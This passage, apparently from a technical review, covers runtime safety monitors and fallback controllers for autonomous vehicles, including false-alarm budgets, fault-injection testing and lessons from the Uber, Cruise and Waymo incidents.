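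These results don't transfer directly to a motorway. The model car never exceeded 1.5 m/s, and the equations for its motion ignore tyre slip. The researchers predicted one second ahead because the car could stop in that time. The motorway car needs about 4.5 seconds to stop, including the delay before braking, and reachable sets grow quickly in that time.

### Neural-network controllers

To verify a neural-network controller directly, engineers have to bound its output for every state the car could be in, use those bounds to work out which states the car could reach next, and repeat. Musau and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most methods could not handle networks as large as those in current use, which may have millions or billions of parameters. If the network steers from camera images, engineers would also need a model of what the camera would show from every possible position.

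Their monitor avoids both problems by analysing only the command, not the network. The calculation takes the same form whether the command comes from a few lines of code or from a model with 34 billion parameters. But the monitor assumes the command stays fixed for the whole second, so it can reject the start of a turn that the network would have straightened out in time.

In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) used a much simpler network, whose three inputs were the car's errors in heading, sideways position and speed. They combined two checks in a racing simulator. One used conditions from an offline proof to test whether the car could still reach its next waypoint within a set tolerance of the ideal path. The other calculated reachable sets to test whether the car was about to leave the track or hit something.

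On an L-shaped track, the waypoint check repeatedly raised alarms even though the car stayed close to the centreline. Some alarms came between passing one waypoint and receiving the next. Others came from steering corrections that the simplified vehicle model didn't allow for. The reachability check raised no alarms. The researchers therefore let the network keep driving when only the waypoint check failed, and used the fallback when the reachability check failed. On two tracks with unfamiliar bends, the network stayed on the track with this arrangement but left it when driving alone.

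In a test with moving obstacles, the fallback took over as the car passed one of them. Lin and colleagues say that either the car had strayed from its plan or the plan had left too little room. A tracking bound could show which, since the plan was at fault if the car stayed within the bound, and otherwise the problem lay with the controller or an assumption about the car.

### Proving that the fallback is safe

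A fallback has to take over while the car is in the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the car safe. Engineers call the condition that defines this set an **invariant** because it stays true while the fallback drives.

A **barrier function** turns this into a calculation. It is a number *h* that is zero or more inside the set and negative outside. If *h* can't decrease when it is zero, the car can't leave the set. For a fallback that brakes at a deceleration *a* towards a stationary obstacle at a distance *g*, a suitable function is

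*h* = *g* − *v*²/(2*a*)

The quantity *h* is the distance left over after the car stops. While the car brakes, *g* shrinks at a rate of *v*. The stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, because *v* falls by *a* every second. So *h* stays constant, and a car that starts with *h* ≥ 0 stops in time.

The same calculation shows the effect of a wrong assumption. At 25 m/s, with an obstacle 60 metres away and an assumed deceleration of 6 m/s², *h* is 7.9 metres. If the road is wet and the car brakes at only 3 m/s², *h* initially falls at 12.5 m/s and reaches zero in under 0.7 seconds. A monitor that tracks *h* during braking could detect this well before the impact, though by then steering may be the best option left.

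When a fallback depends on other components, engineers can divide the proof into contracts. Each contract states what a component assumes and what it guarantees. The component-based Simplex design by Phan and colleagues uses this rule:

1. Component A guarantees a property *q* if *p* holds.
2. Component B guarantees *p* without any assumptions.
3. A and B together therefore guarantee *q*.

In a car, A could be a fallback planner that guarantees a safe stop on the hard shoulder if the car stays within 0.3 metres of the plan, and B could be the controller that keeps the car within that distance. If only B's backup controller can guarantee that distance, both components have to switch together.

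Contracts keep the proofs manageable. Without them, engineers would have to analyse up to 64 combinations for six components that each have a normal and a backup controller. But Phan and colleagues assume that computing takes negligible time and that other components can read each new value instantly. A car with noticeable delays would need contracts that account for them.

### Checking the fallback's plan while the car drives

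Some good fallbacks are too complicated to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the offline proof with a check of each plan the fallback produces. Their design works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The fallback adds further commands that should bring the vehicle to safety, such as steering to the roadside and stopping.
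3. The monitor checks that the vehicle would stay safe throughout this sequence and then indefinitely if it kept repeating the last command.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the one in storage. If it fails or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old one.
5. The vehicle carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the process repeats.

The vehicle must start with a safe sequence. After that, the monitor only replaces one safe sequence with another, and what remains of a safe sequence after its first command is also safe. By induction, the vehicle is safe at every step, even if both controllers are faulty. Pek and colleagues use similar reasoning for their fail-safe trajectories, but here the main controller and the fallback can have any design.

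This proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new sequence, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second result. The main controller keeps control at every step if the vehicle can recover from each of the controller's commands, the fallback finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence. Real components will sometimes fail to meet these conditions, which leads to extra interventions but doesn't reduce safety.

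In one case study, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The monitor rejected new sequences ten times, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required 1.7. In tests with seven robots, computing reachable sets that allowed for sensor errors or disturbances took about two milliseconds or less.

The other study simulated F-16 aircraft and used neural networks for collision avoidance as the fallback. The networks are compressed versions of a system designed for encounters between two aircraft. When three aircraft used them directly, two came within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot limit for a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet.

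The aircraft study is impressive because both controllers were unsafe, but its margins would be too small for real flight. It checked sequences by simulation rather than with reachable sets, so a small disturbance could eliminate the remaining half-foot margin. Speed is also a problem. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor simulating 15 in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. If a check takes too long, the aircraft stay safe by following their stored sequence, but they abandon their course more often.

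### Deriving the monitor's conditions from a proof

A monitor can also fail because its designers chose the wrong conditions to test. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the conditions from a safety proof. Engineers write a model of the controller and the physics, and prove that the model is always safe. A theorem prover then computes the conditions that measurements and commands must satisfy for the real system to match the model.

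Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose it holds 10 litres, contains 9.5 litres and has a controller that runs at least every two seconds. A monitor that only tested whether the level was above 10 litres would raise its alarm after the tank had overflowed. The proof instead limits the inflow to the remaining space divided by the time to the next decision, which is 0.5/2 = 0.25 litres per second. ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

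| Monitor | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the proven model allows the command | It rejects an inflow of 0.5 litres per second |
| Model monitor | Whether the model can explain the latest measurements | After one second at 0.25 litres per second, it expects 9.75 litres and raises an alarm at 9.9 |
| Prediction monitor | Whether the command is safe if the real system deviates by a limited amount | If the real inflow can be 0.05 litres per second too high, it allows a command of at most 0.20 |

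For a car, the model monitor is a form of execution check. It compares the car's latest movement with the model's prediction, with some tolerance because no model is exact. An alarm means that the safety proof may no longer apply. The car may already be in danger by then, so the prediction monitor has to keep enough margin. Designers can ensure this only if they can bound how far the real car will deviate from the model.

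The prover does the difficult reasoning before the car drives, so the monitor only has to do simple arithmetic. Mitsch and Platzer applied the method to several existing models. The safety proof took 38 steps for a water tank, 969 for adaptive cruise control and 3,350 for a ground robot. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors can't fully observe.

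### From a correct formula to a correct program

Programmers can still introduce errors when they turn a correct formula into software. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) generated the executable program for the controller and its monitors, with proofs that link the program to the original model. They tested the generated program on robot hardware.

Rounding is one source of error, because a processor rounds numbers that a proof treats as exact. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a summary of this work, mentions proofs about interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. If the gap to the next car is between 58.1 and 58.3 metres and the minimum is 58.2, the monitor has to treat the gap as too small.

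Checkers for traffic rules can be verified in a similar way. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016) defines a safe following distance in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and proves that its checker applies the definition correctly. The proof rules out programming errors in the checker, but the result still depends on the assumed reaction time and braking. Rizaldi and colleagues later formalized part of the German law on overtaking.

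A correct answer also has to arrive in time. Musau and colleagues report the longest calculation times they observed, because they could not derive a worst case for a program running on ordinary Linux. On a laptop, up to 2.8 percent of calculations exceeded their 25-millisecond limit, or roughly one every two seconds. The longest typically took about 28 milliseconds, which still fitted within the 50 milliseconds between commands. On the model car's own computer, fewer than 2 percent exceeded the limit. These are good results for a prototype, but proving that calculations always finish in time would require a real-time operating system and an upper bound on how long each one can take.

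### A proven monitor with a weak rule

Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, describe a monitor that corrects individual commands. They simulated an adaptive cruise control system that had to stay more than 10 metres behind a car travelling at 50 km/h. A faulty controller kept issuing commands to accelerate, which would have broken the rule without the monitor. The monitor changed its commands four times:

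| Time | Gap | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 99 m | Delays a command to accelerate until the gap exceeds 100 m |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Inserts a command to hold speed |
| 9.0 s | 79 m | Blocks a command to accelerate |
| 10.7 s | 70 m | Inserts a command to slow down |

The controller issued commands only once a second, so two of these corrections came between commands. A monitor that acted only when a command arrived would have made them later. After 15 seconds, the gap was still 56 metres and the two cars were travelling at almost the same speed.

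Sarwar and colleagues prove that the output always obeys the rule if every permitted state has at least one action that leads to another permitted state. The method also requires a model simple enough for the monitor to predict exactly when a limit will be reached. The average response time was 4.67 milliseconds, but the paper gives no worst-case time and reports only this scenario in detail.

The proof doesn't show that 10 metres is a safe distance. If both cars travel at 50 km/h, the RSS formula with the values used earlier requires about 23 metres. A car that followed at 11 metres would obey the proven rule and could still hit the car in front if that car braked hard. The simulation didn't reveal this because the front car never changed speed.

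The proof also does not cover perception. Both this monitor and the one on the model racing car take the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given. Engineers can allow for errors of a known size in these data. But if a lorry is missing from the data, the set of places the car must avoid does not include the lorry's position, so the monitor can classify a path through the lorry as safe without any error in its calculation.

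The vehicle model is another assumption. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof applies to a real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. A model monitor can detect some mismatches between the model and the car, but only after they affect the car's motion. On an icy road, for example, a car holding a steady speed may behave exactly as the model predicts until it brakes.

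## Setting alarm thresholds and judging the monitor fit for the road

A proof can show that a monitor applies its rule correctly, but engineers have to measure how often that rule raises an alarm in ordinary traffic. The false alarm rate acceptable in a real car is far lower than most rates measured on benchmarks.

### False alarms per hour

A planner that runs at 10 Hz makes 36,000 plans an hour. In the comparison described earlier, the most accurate monitor that Yu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged four of the 74 plans that matched their stated reasoning, or 5.4 percent. At that rate, a car whose plans all matched would produce about 1,950 false alarms an hour. To limit false alarms to one per 100 hours, the monitor could flag no more than about three in ten million such plans, a rate nearly 200,000 times lower.

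The figure rises to about 7,100 alarms an hour if any alarm on a safe plan counts as false. The same monitor flagged 18 of 91 safe plans, many of which contradicted their text harmlessly.

These numbers illustrate the size of the problem but don't predict what would happen on a road, because the benchmark scenes don't represent ordinary traffic. Seventy-four plans are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from roughly 2 to 13 percent, or from 750 to 4,700 alarms an hour.

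Consecutive plans are also nearly identical, so false alarms come in clusters. If a bend in the road causes false alarms for five seconds, the monitor may flag 50 plans in a row. If every cause lasted that long, 1,950 flags an hour would be only 39 episodes. It is better to count episodes than flags, because a car that is already slowing down doesn't start again at the next flag. A designer could count alarms less than five seconds apart as one episode.

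Alarms are also much less likely to be correct on the road than in a benchmark. In the benchmark, about a quarter of the plans were inconsistent, and 84 percent of this monitor's alarms were correct. If only one plan in 1,000 were inconsistent and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct.

### How many false alarms are acceptable

The acceptable number depends on what the car does after an alarm. Suppose that one in 10,000 needless hard stops on a motorway causes a collision. One such stop per 100 hours would then cause one collision per million hours. That is 100 times the target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour that TTTech Auto gives for a complete Level 4 system. The limit on false alarms is the acceptable collision rate divided by the chance that one false alarm causes a collision:

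10⁻⁸ / 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴ per hour

One needless hard stop per 10,000 hours would therefore use up the entire target. Milder responses can have larger budgets. The budgets in this table are examples, and the last column treats every flagged plan as a separate alarm.

| Response to an alarm | Budget for false alarms | Highest rate per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Record the plan for review | 100 per hour | 1 in 360 |
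| Request a new plan | 1 per hour | 1 in 36,000 |
| Slow down gently | 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 3.6 million |
| Stop hard using the fallback | 1 per 10,000 hours | 1 in 360 million |

At its strictest setting, the best monitor in the benchmark still flagged one of the 74 consistent plans. If that rate held on the road, the monitor would raise about 490 false alarms an hour, which would exceed even the budget for recording plans.

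A false alarm rate that seems low for one car can be a burden for a fleet. Waymo's November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). If each vehicle drove 16 hours a day with one false alarm per 100 hours, the fleet would produce about 720 false alarms a day. If each alarm required help from a remote operator, the company would need enough staff to answer one every two minutes on average.

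### What waiting for repeated alarms can achieve

If the monitor's errors were independent from one plan to the next, waiting for several alarms in a row would solve the problem quickly:

| Alarms required in a row | False alarms if errors were independent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,950 per hour |
| 2 | 105 per hour |
| 3 | 6 per hour |
| 4 | 1 per 3 hours |
| 5 | 1 per 60 hours |
| 6 | 1 per 1,100 hours |

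Waiting for the sixth alarm would take half a second, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 12.5 metres. However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. In the test of repeated alarms by Yu and colleagues, two of the 67 consistent plans still caused false alarms under the two-in-a-row rule, and requiring a third alarm removed neither. A rate of two in 67 would still mean more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The sample is small, but the pattern is what you would expect if waiting removed only the false alarms caused by random variation in the judge's answers, and not those caused by a lasting feature of the scene.

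For persistent errors, the designer has to give the monitor better information, as adding lane positions did for bends, or require a second sign of danger before a drastic response. Conformal thresholds can set a target false-alarm rate, but a target of one in 3.6 million plans would require at least that many scores from comparable normal driving.

### Replaying recorded drives

Engineers can start testing by running the planner and the monitor on recorded sensor data, using the computer that the car will use and delivering each message at its original time. The main measure is false-alarm episodes per hour, reported separately for each type of road, weather and manoeuvre. Engineers should also report the slowest verdict. They should count the plans with no verdict too, because a monitor that skips difficult plans can look more accurate than it is.

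The amount of test data limits how low a false-alarm rate a test can establish. If the monitor raises no false alarms in *T* independent hours, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about 3/*T* per hour. Showing that it raises fewer than one per 100 hours therefore takes 300 hours with no false alarms, or 474 hours with one. A test of 74 plans with no false alarms would show only that the rate is below about 4 percent of plans, which still allows more than 1,400 false alarms an hour.

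The engineers need separate recordings for choosing the threshold and for measuring how well the monitor performs with it. They also need people to judge each alarm. An alarm during an uneventful drive may still be correct, because the planner can produce a dangerous plan that the recorded car, driven by someone else, never followed.

Replay also can't show how a mistake develops, because each plan has to start from the recorded car's position. If the planner outputs a lane change but the recorded car stayed in its lane, the next image still shows the view from that lane.

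### Injecting faults

Recordings of normal driving contain few failures, so they provide little information about how often the monitor misses one. Engineers can create failures by changing a message or disabling a component while the system runs. These failures should cover the planner, perception and the declared intent, because a monitor can catch failures in one and miss them in another.

| Part | Injected fault on the motorway | Check that should raise the alarm |
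|---|---|---|
| Planner | Declares "keep lane" and plans a path into the left lane | Consistency check |
| Planner | Plans a path into a stopped lorry | Safety check |
| Planner | Stops sending new trajectories | Timer |
| Perception | Omits the lorry from the object list | Safety check with its own detector |
| Perception | Places the car one metre to the right of its true position | Execution check with a second measurement |
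| Declaration | Keeps sending "change lane left" after the manoeuvre ends | Time limit on the label |
| Declaration | States that the road is clear when a pedestrian is crossing | Safety check with its own detector |

The measures are the share of faults detected and the time left when the alarm sounds. In the earlier braking example, the car needs 59.6 metres to stop. If a lorry is 100 metres ahead when the planner starts to ignore it, the alarm has to sound within 1.6 seconds. The test should count a correct alarm after two seconds as a miss, unless the fallback can steer around the lorry.

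An overall detection rate can hide a type of fault that the monitor always misses. A monitor that detects all 900 altered labels and none of 100 missing lorries has a detection rate of 90 percent. Engineers should therefore report each type of fault separately. Even if the monitor detects a given type in all of 300 independent trials, its true miss rate for that type could still be about 1 percent.

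Some test faults should affect both the planner and the monitor, such as a dirty camera that both use or an error in a shared map. Others should affect only the monitor. If it crashes, the rest of the car has to detect that its messages have stopped. It also helps to have a separate team choose some of the faults, since the monitor's designers will tend to think of the ones they designed it to catch.

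### Letting the fallback act

A monitor can detect a fault in time and still make the outcome worse. A closed-loop trial, in which each action changes what happens next, tests for this by letting the fallback take over, first in a simulator and later on a test track.

Each scenario should run in three versions:

1. The planner drives without the monitor.
2. The monitor runs, but its alarms have no effect.
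3. The monitor runs and the fallback takes over after an alarm.

The first two should give the same results. If they differ, the monitor is affecting the driving in some way other than by intervening, as the steering limits did in the study by Li and colleagues. The difference between the second and third shows the effect of intervention. The measures are collisions prevented, collisions caused, and time spent in the fallback. Engineers need to count both kinds of collision because an intervention can also cause a crash, as may have happened with one of the model racing-car controllers.

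Engineers should also trigger false alarms in simulation, both at random moments and at awkward ones, such as halfway through a lane change or with a lorry close behind. This lets them estimate the probability that a needless intervention causes a collision, which they need for the budget calculation. The simulated drivers behind must react at realistic speeds, because if they brake instantly, every needless stop will look harmless.

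### Silent running on the fleet

The next step is to run the monitor in real traffic without letting it intervene. Cars driven by people or by an already approved system can carry it and record its alarms. The first measure is again **false-alarm episodes per hour**, now on the roads where the cars will operate. The second is the **share of real incidents that an alarm preceded**, along with how many seconds earlier the alarm came. Incidents can include collisions, traffic violations and takeovers by a safety driver.

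Rare events take many hours to measure. To show that the monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 hours, the fleet must drive 30,000 hours without one. A hundred cars driving 16 hours a day would take 19 days. If they all drove the same few streets, the hours would be far from independent, and the result would be weak evidence about other places.

Silent running can't show what the fallback would have done, because the original driver stays in control. An alarm may have been correct even if no incident followed, for instance because another driver swerved out of the way. After silent running, the company can enable the mildest responses first and add hard stops only when the evidence supports them. It should repeat the tests when it changes the planner, since a new planner may make different mistakes and word its statements differently.

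### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Real incidents suggest faults that a test should include. The accounts cited here for the next three incidents don't compare a declared manoeuvre with a planned trajectory, so these incidents are not evidence for or against consistency checks.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation that the car's radar had detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact, before she entered its lane. The car's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

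The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, it treated her as a new object after each change and lost the record of her movement, so it could not calculate that a collision was likely. The system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. A function called "action suppression", which Uber's engineers had added to avoid needless extreme manoeuvres, then held back the braking.

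A safety check that tracked objects by position, regardless of class, could have helped. At 18 m/s (40 mph), with the 0.3-second delay and braking of 6 m/s² used earlier, a car needs 32.4 metres to stop, so the check has to trigger braking about 1.8 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian. The car first detected the pedestrian 3.8 seconds before that deadline. At 1.2 seconds before impact it was too late to stop, but immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 11 m/s.

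The monitor would also have needed different assumptions about pedestrians from the planner's. If it had also assumed that they cross only at crosswalks, it could have made the same mistake. The framework by Pek and colleagues avoids this by dropping such an assumption once a person breaks the rule.

An alarm would also have had to brake the car or alert the operator. Streetsblog USA (2018) quotes the NTSB's preliminary report, in which Uber said it had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce erratic behaviour. The company relied on the human operator to intervene, but the system did not alert the operator. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking. According to The Nation Thailand, the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. If an operator takes 2.5 seconds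 to look up and brake, an audible warning four seconds before impact could give them enough time to stop a car at this speed.

The crash also shows a danger in persistence rules. A monitor that requires five consecutive detections of a pedestrian and restarts the count whenever the classification changes might never raise an alarm for an object that keeps switching between "vehicle" and "other". Counting detections of any solid object with a continuous position, whatever its class, would avoid this. A fault-injection test could check for the problem by switching an object's class several times as the object approaches the car's path.

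### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi steered right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. According to Cruise's recall filing, published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the system mistook this for a side collision. The car should have stayed where it was, but the system commanded it to pull over out of traffic, which dragged the pedestrian forward.

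Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the collision, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). After falling to the ground, the pedestrian was out of view of the lidar-based detection. The car failed to recognize that it was already in the kerb lane and moved about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph to reach the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

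The harmful movement was a response meant to make the situation safer. A label such as "pull over" would not have revealed the error, because the recall filing describes a car that was commanded to pull over and moved forward, and does not report that it deviated from the command.

A check before the pullover could have helped. After a collision, a monitor could keep the car stationary until it had accounted for every person it was tracking nearby. If it loses track of someone within a few metres of the car and no sensor shows them leaving, it should treat them as still there. The car could then move only after a camera under it or a remote operator confirmed that the way was clear. Staying put also has risks, for instance on a railway crossing, so a designer would have to decide when these outweigh the risk to a person under the car.

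A second estimate of the car's lane could also have shown that the pullover was unnecessary. Either check would have to cover the fallback as well as the planner. In the AD-EYE design described earlier, no component checks the fallback's output while the car drives, so a similar error there could go unnoticed. Closed-loop tests should therefore continue after a simulated collision and include people the sensors can no longer detect.

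### Waymo's closed lanes, 2026

Waymo recalled its driving software twice in 2026 because cars had entered closed freeway lanes. The first recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo updated the software in June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

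The problem returned in eight more events between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on the second recall report, 26E086. Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. CarScoops reported that Waymo still had no final fix at the end of November.

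The July filing gives two causes for the May events, and each cause calls for a different check. One is that some cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone. A monitor that relied on the same perception would probably have failed too, so it would need other information, such as a list of planned closures or a simple detector for rows of cones. A list would not include a lane that a crew had just closed.

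The other cause was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In that case, a collision check alone could pass a plan to enter the closed lane if the lane was empty, but the monitor could apply a separate rule against crossing a row of cones. A veto would leave the car facing the hazard it was trying to avoid, so the fallback would work only if the car had room to slow down in its own lane. The July filing doesn't mention whether Waymo's onboard validation layer flagged any of these plans.

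The events also show how long a company has to wait before concluding that a fix works. Eight events in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. If the November update had changed nothing and events were independent, there would have been about a 50 percent chance of three days without an event. The company would need two weeks without an event to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen at all. Since several cars often enter the same closure on the same day, the wait would actually be longer. Koopman had already criticized the recurrence of such events after quick fixes in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written at the time of the first recall.

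A manoeuvre label could be more useful for another Waymo fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still extended. If the planner declared "stop for school bus", a monitor could hold the car until the monitor's own camera showed that the lights were off and the arm was retracted.

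### Deriving monitoring requirements from a safety case

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) propose a way to find some missing checks before an incident exposes them. They start with the **safety case**, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a defined setting.

The safety case consists of claims, such as "the object detector meets its safety requirement", and the evidence for them. Engineers go through it and ask what could happen after release to make each claim false. They record each possibility as a challenge, along with the evidence that would show it had occurred. These are examples from the paper's argument for an object detector:

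| Claim | What could undermine it after release | Evidence to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its requirement | It performs worse on the road | Missed detections across the fleet |
| The test cases cover the operating conditions | The real conditions differ from those predicted | Observations of the conditions |
| The test vehicle represents the real one | Someone modifies the real vehicle | Reports of changes |

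For each item, the engineers define what to monitor, the criterion for judging it and the trigger for action. For missed detections, the criterion might be the number per month and the trigger a particular number. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also count inspections and paperwork as runtime monitoring, so their term is broader than the onboard component described here. A company can't use a change report to stop a car, but can learn from it that earlier test results may no longer apply.

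The same method works for a monitor that uses declared intent. Its safety case might contain these claims, with example values:

| Claim | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless hard stops are rare | Fallback episodes that reviewers judge false | Number per 10,000 hours | More than 1 |
| "Keep lane" statements are reliable | A random sample of statements that people check each week | Share that is usable | Below 95% |
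| Labels arrive on time | Delay between the planner and the monitor | Longest delay each day | Over 0.1 s |
| Cars stay out of closed lanes | Entries into closed lanes across the fleet | Number of entries | 1 |

Under the last trigger, the Phoenix event of 11 April would have prompted an immediate review if Waymo had known about it. Its safety committee began meeting on 20 April, the day after five more cars entered construction zones. An overall crash rate would have been a poor trigger because none of the autumn events caused a collision.

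The method's main advantage is that it gives a reason for each monitor, so an assessor can look for claims that nobody is monitoring. The method still depends on engineers foreseeing how a claim could fail. For example, if a safety case never mentioned people under the car, the method would not lead to a check for them.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Three standards cover different parts of an assessment. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by faulty electronics and software. It recommends fault injection, and it lets designers divide a demanding safety requirement between two components if they can show the components are sufficiently independent. An assessor will therefore want an analysis of common-cause failures in the planner and its monitor.

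ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera system that fails to recognize a closed lane. It also calls for developers to keep looking for such hazards after release. UL 4600 requires a safety case and performance indicators that show whether the case's claims remain true in service, so the tables above are close to what it requires.

Regulators also require recording and reporting. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires cars to record events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre or a minimal risk manoeuvre. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant events in service. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates powers to investigate and regulate authorized vehicles in use, and leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

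Since 2021, the US regulator NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It also oversees recalls, which can cover defects that have not yet caused a crash, as in Waymo's recall over closed lanes. States can impose their own restrictions, as California did.

In 2025, none of these standards and rules required a monitor to compare a planner's declared manoeuvre with its trajectory. The event records under Regulation No. 157 come closest, but they show only that a manoeuvre began and not whether the planned path matched it. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving, so a builder should check the recording duties in its final text.

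A company can voluntarily keep fuller records. A trajectory of 64 points with four numbers each takes about one kilobyte, and a short declaration adds perhaps 200 bytes. Recording every plan, declaration and verdict would take about 45 megabytes an hour. If the records also included synchronized timestamps and the car's measured motion, investigators could determine whether the declaration, plan and motion agreed before a crash.
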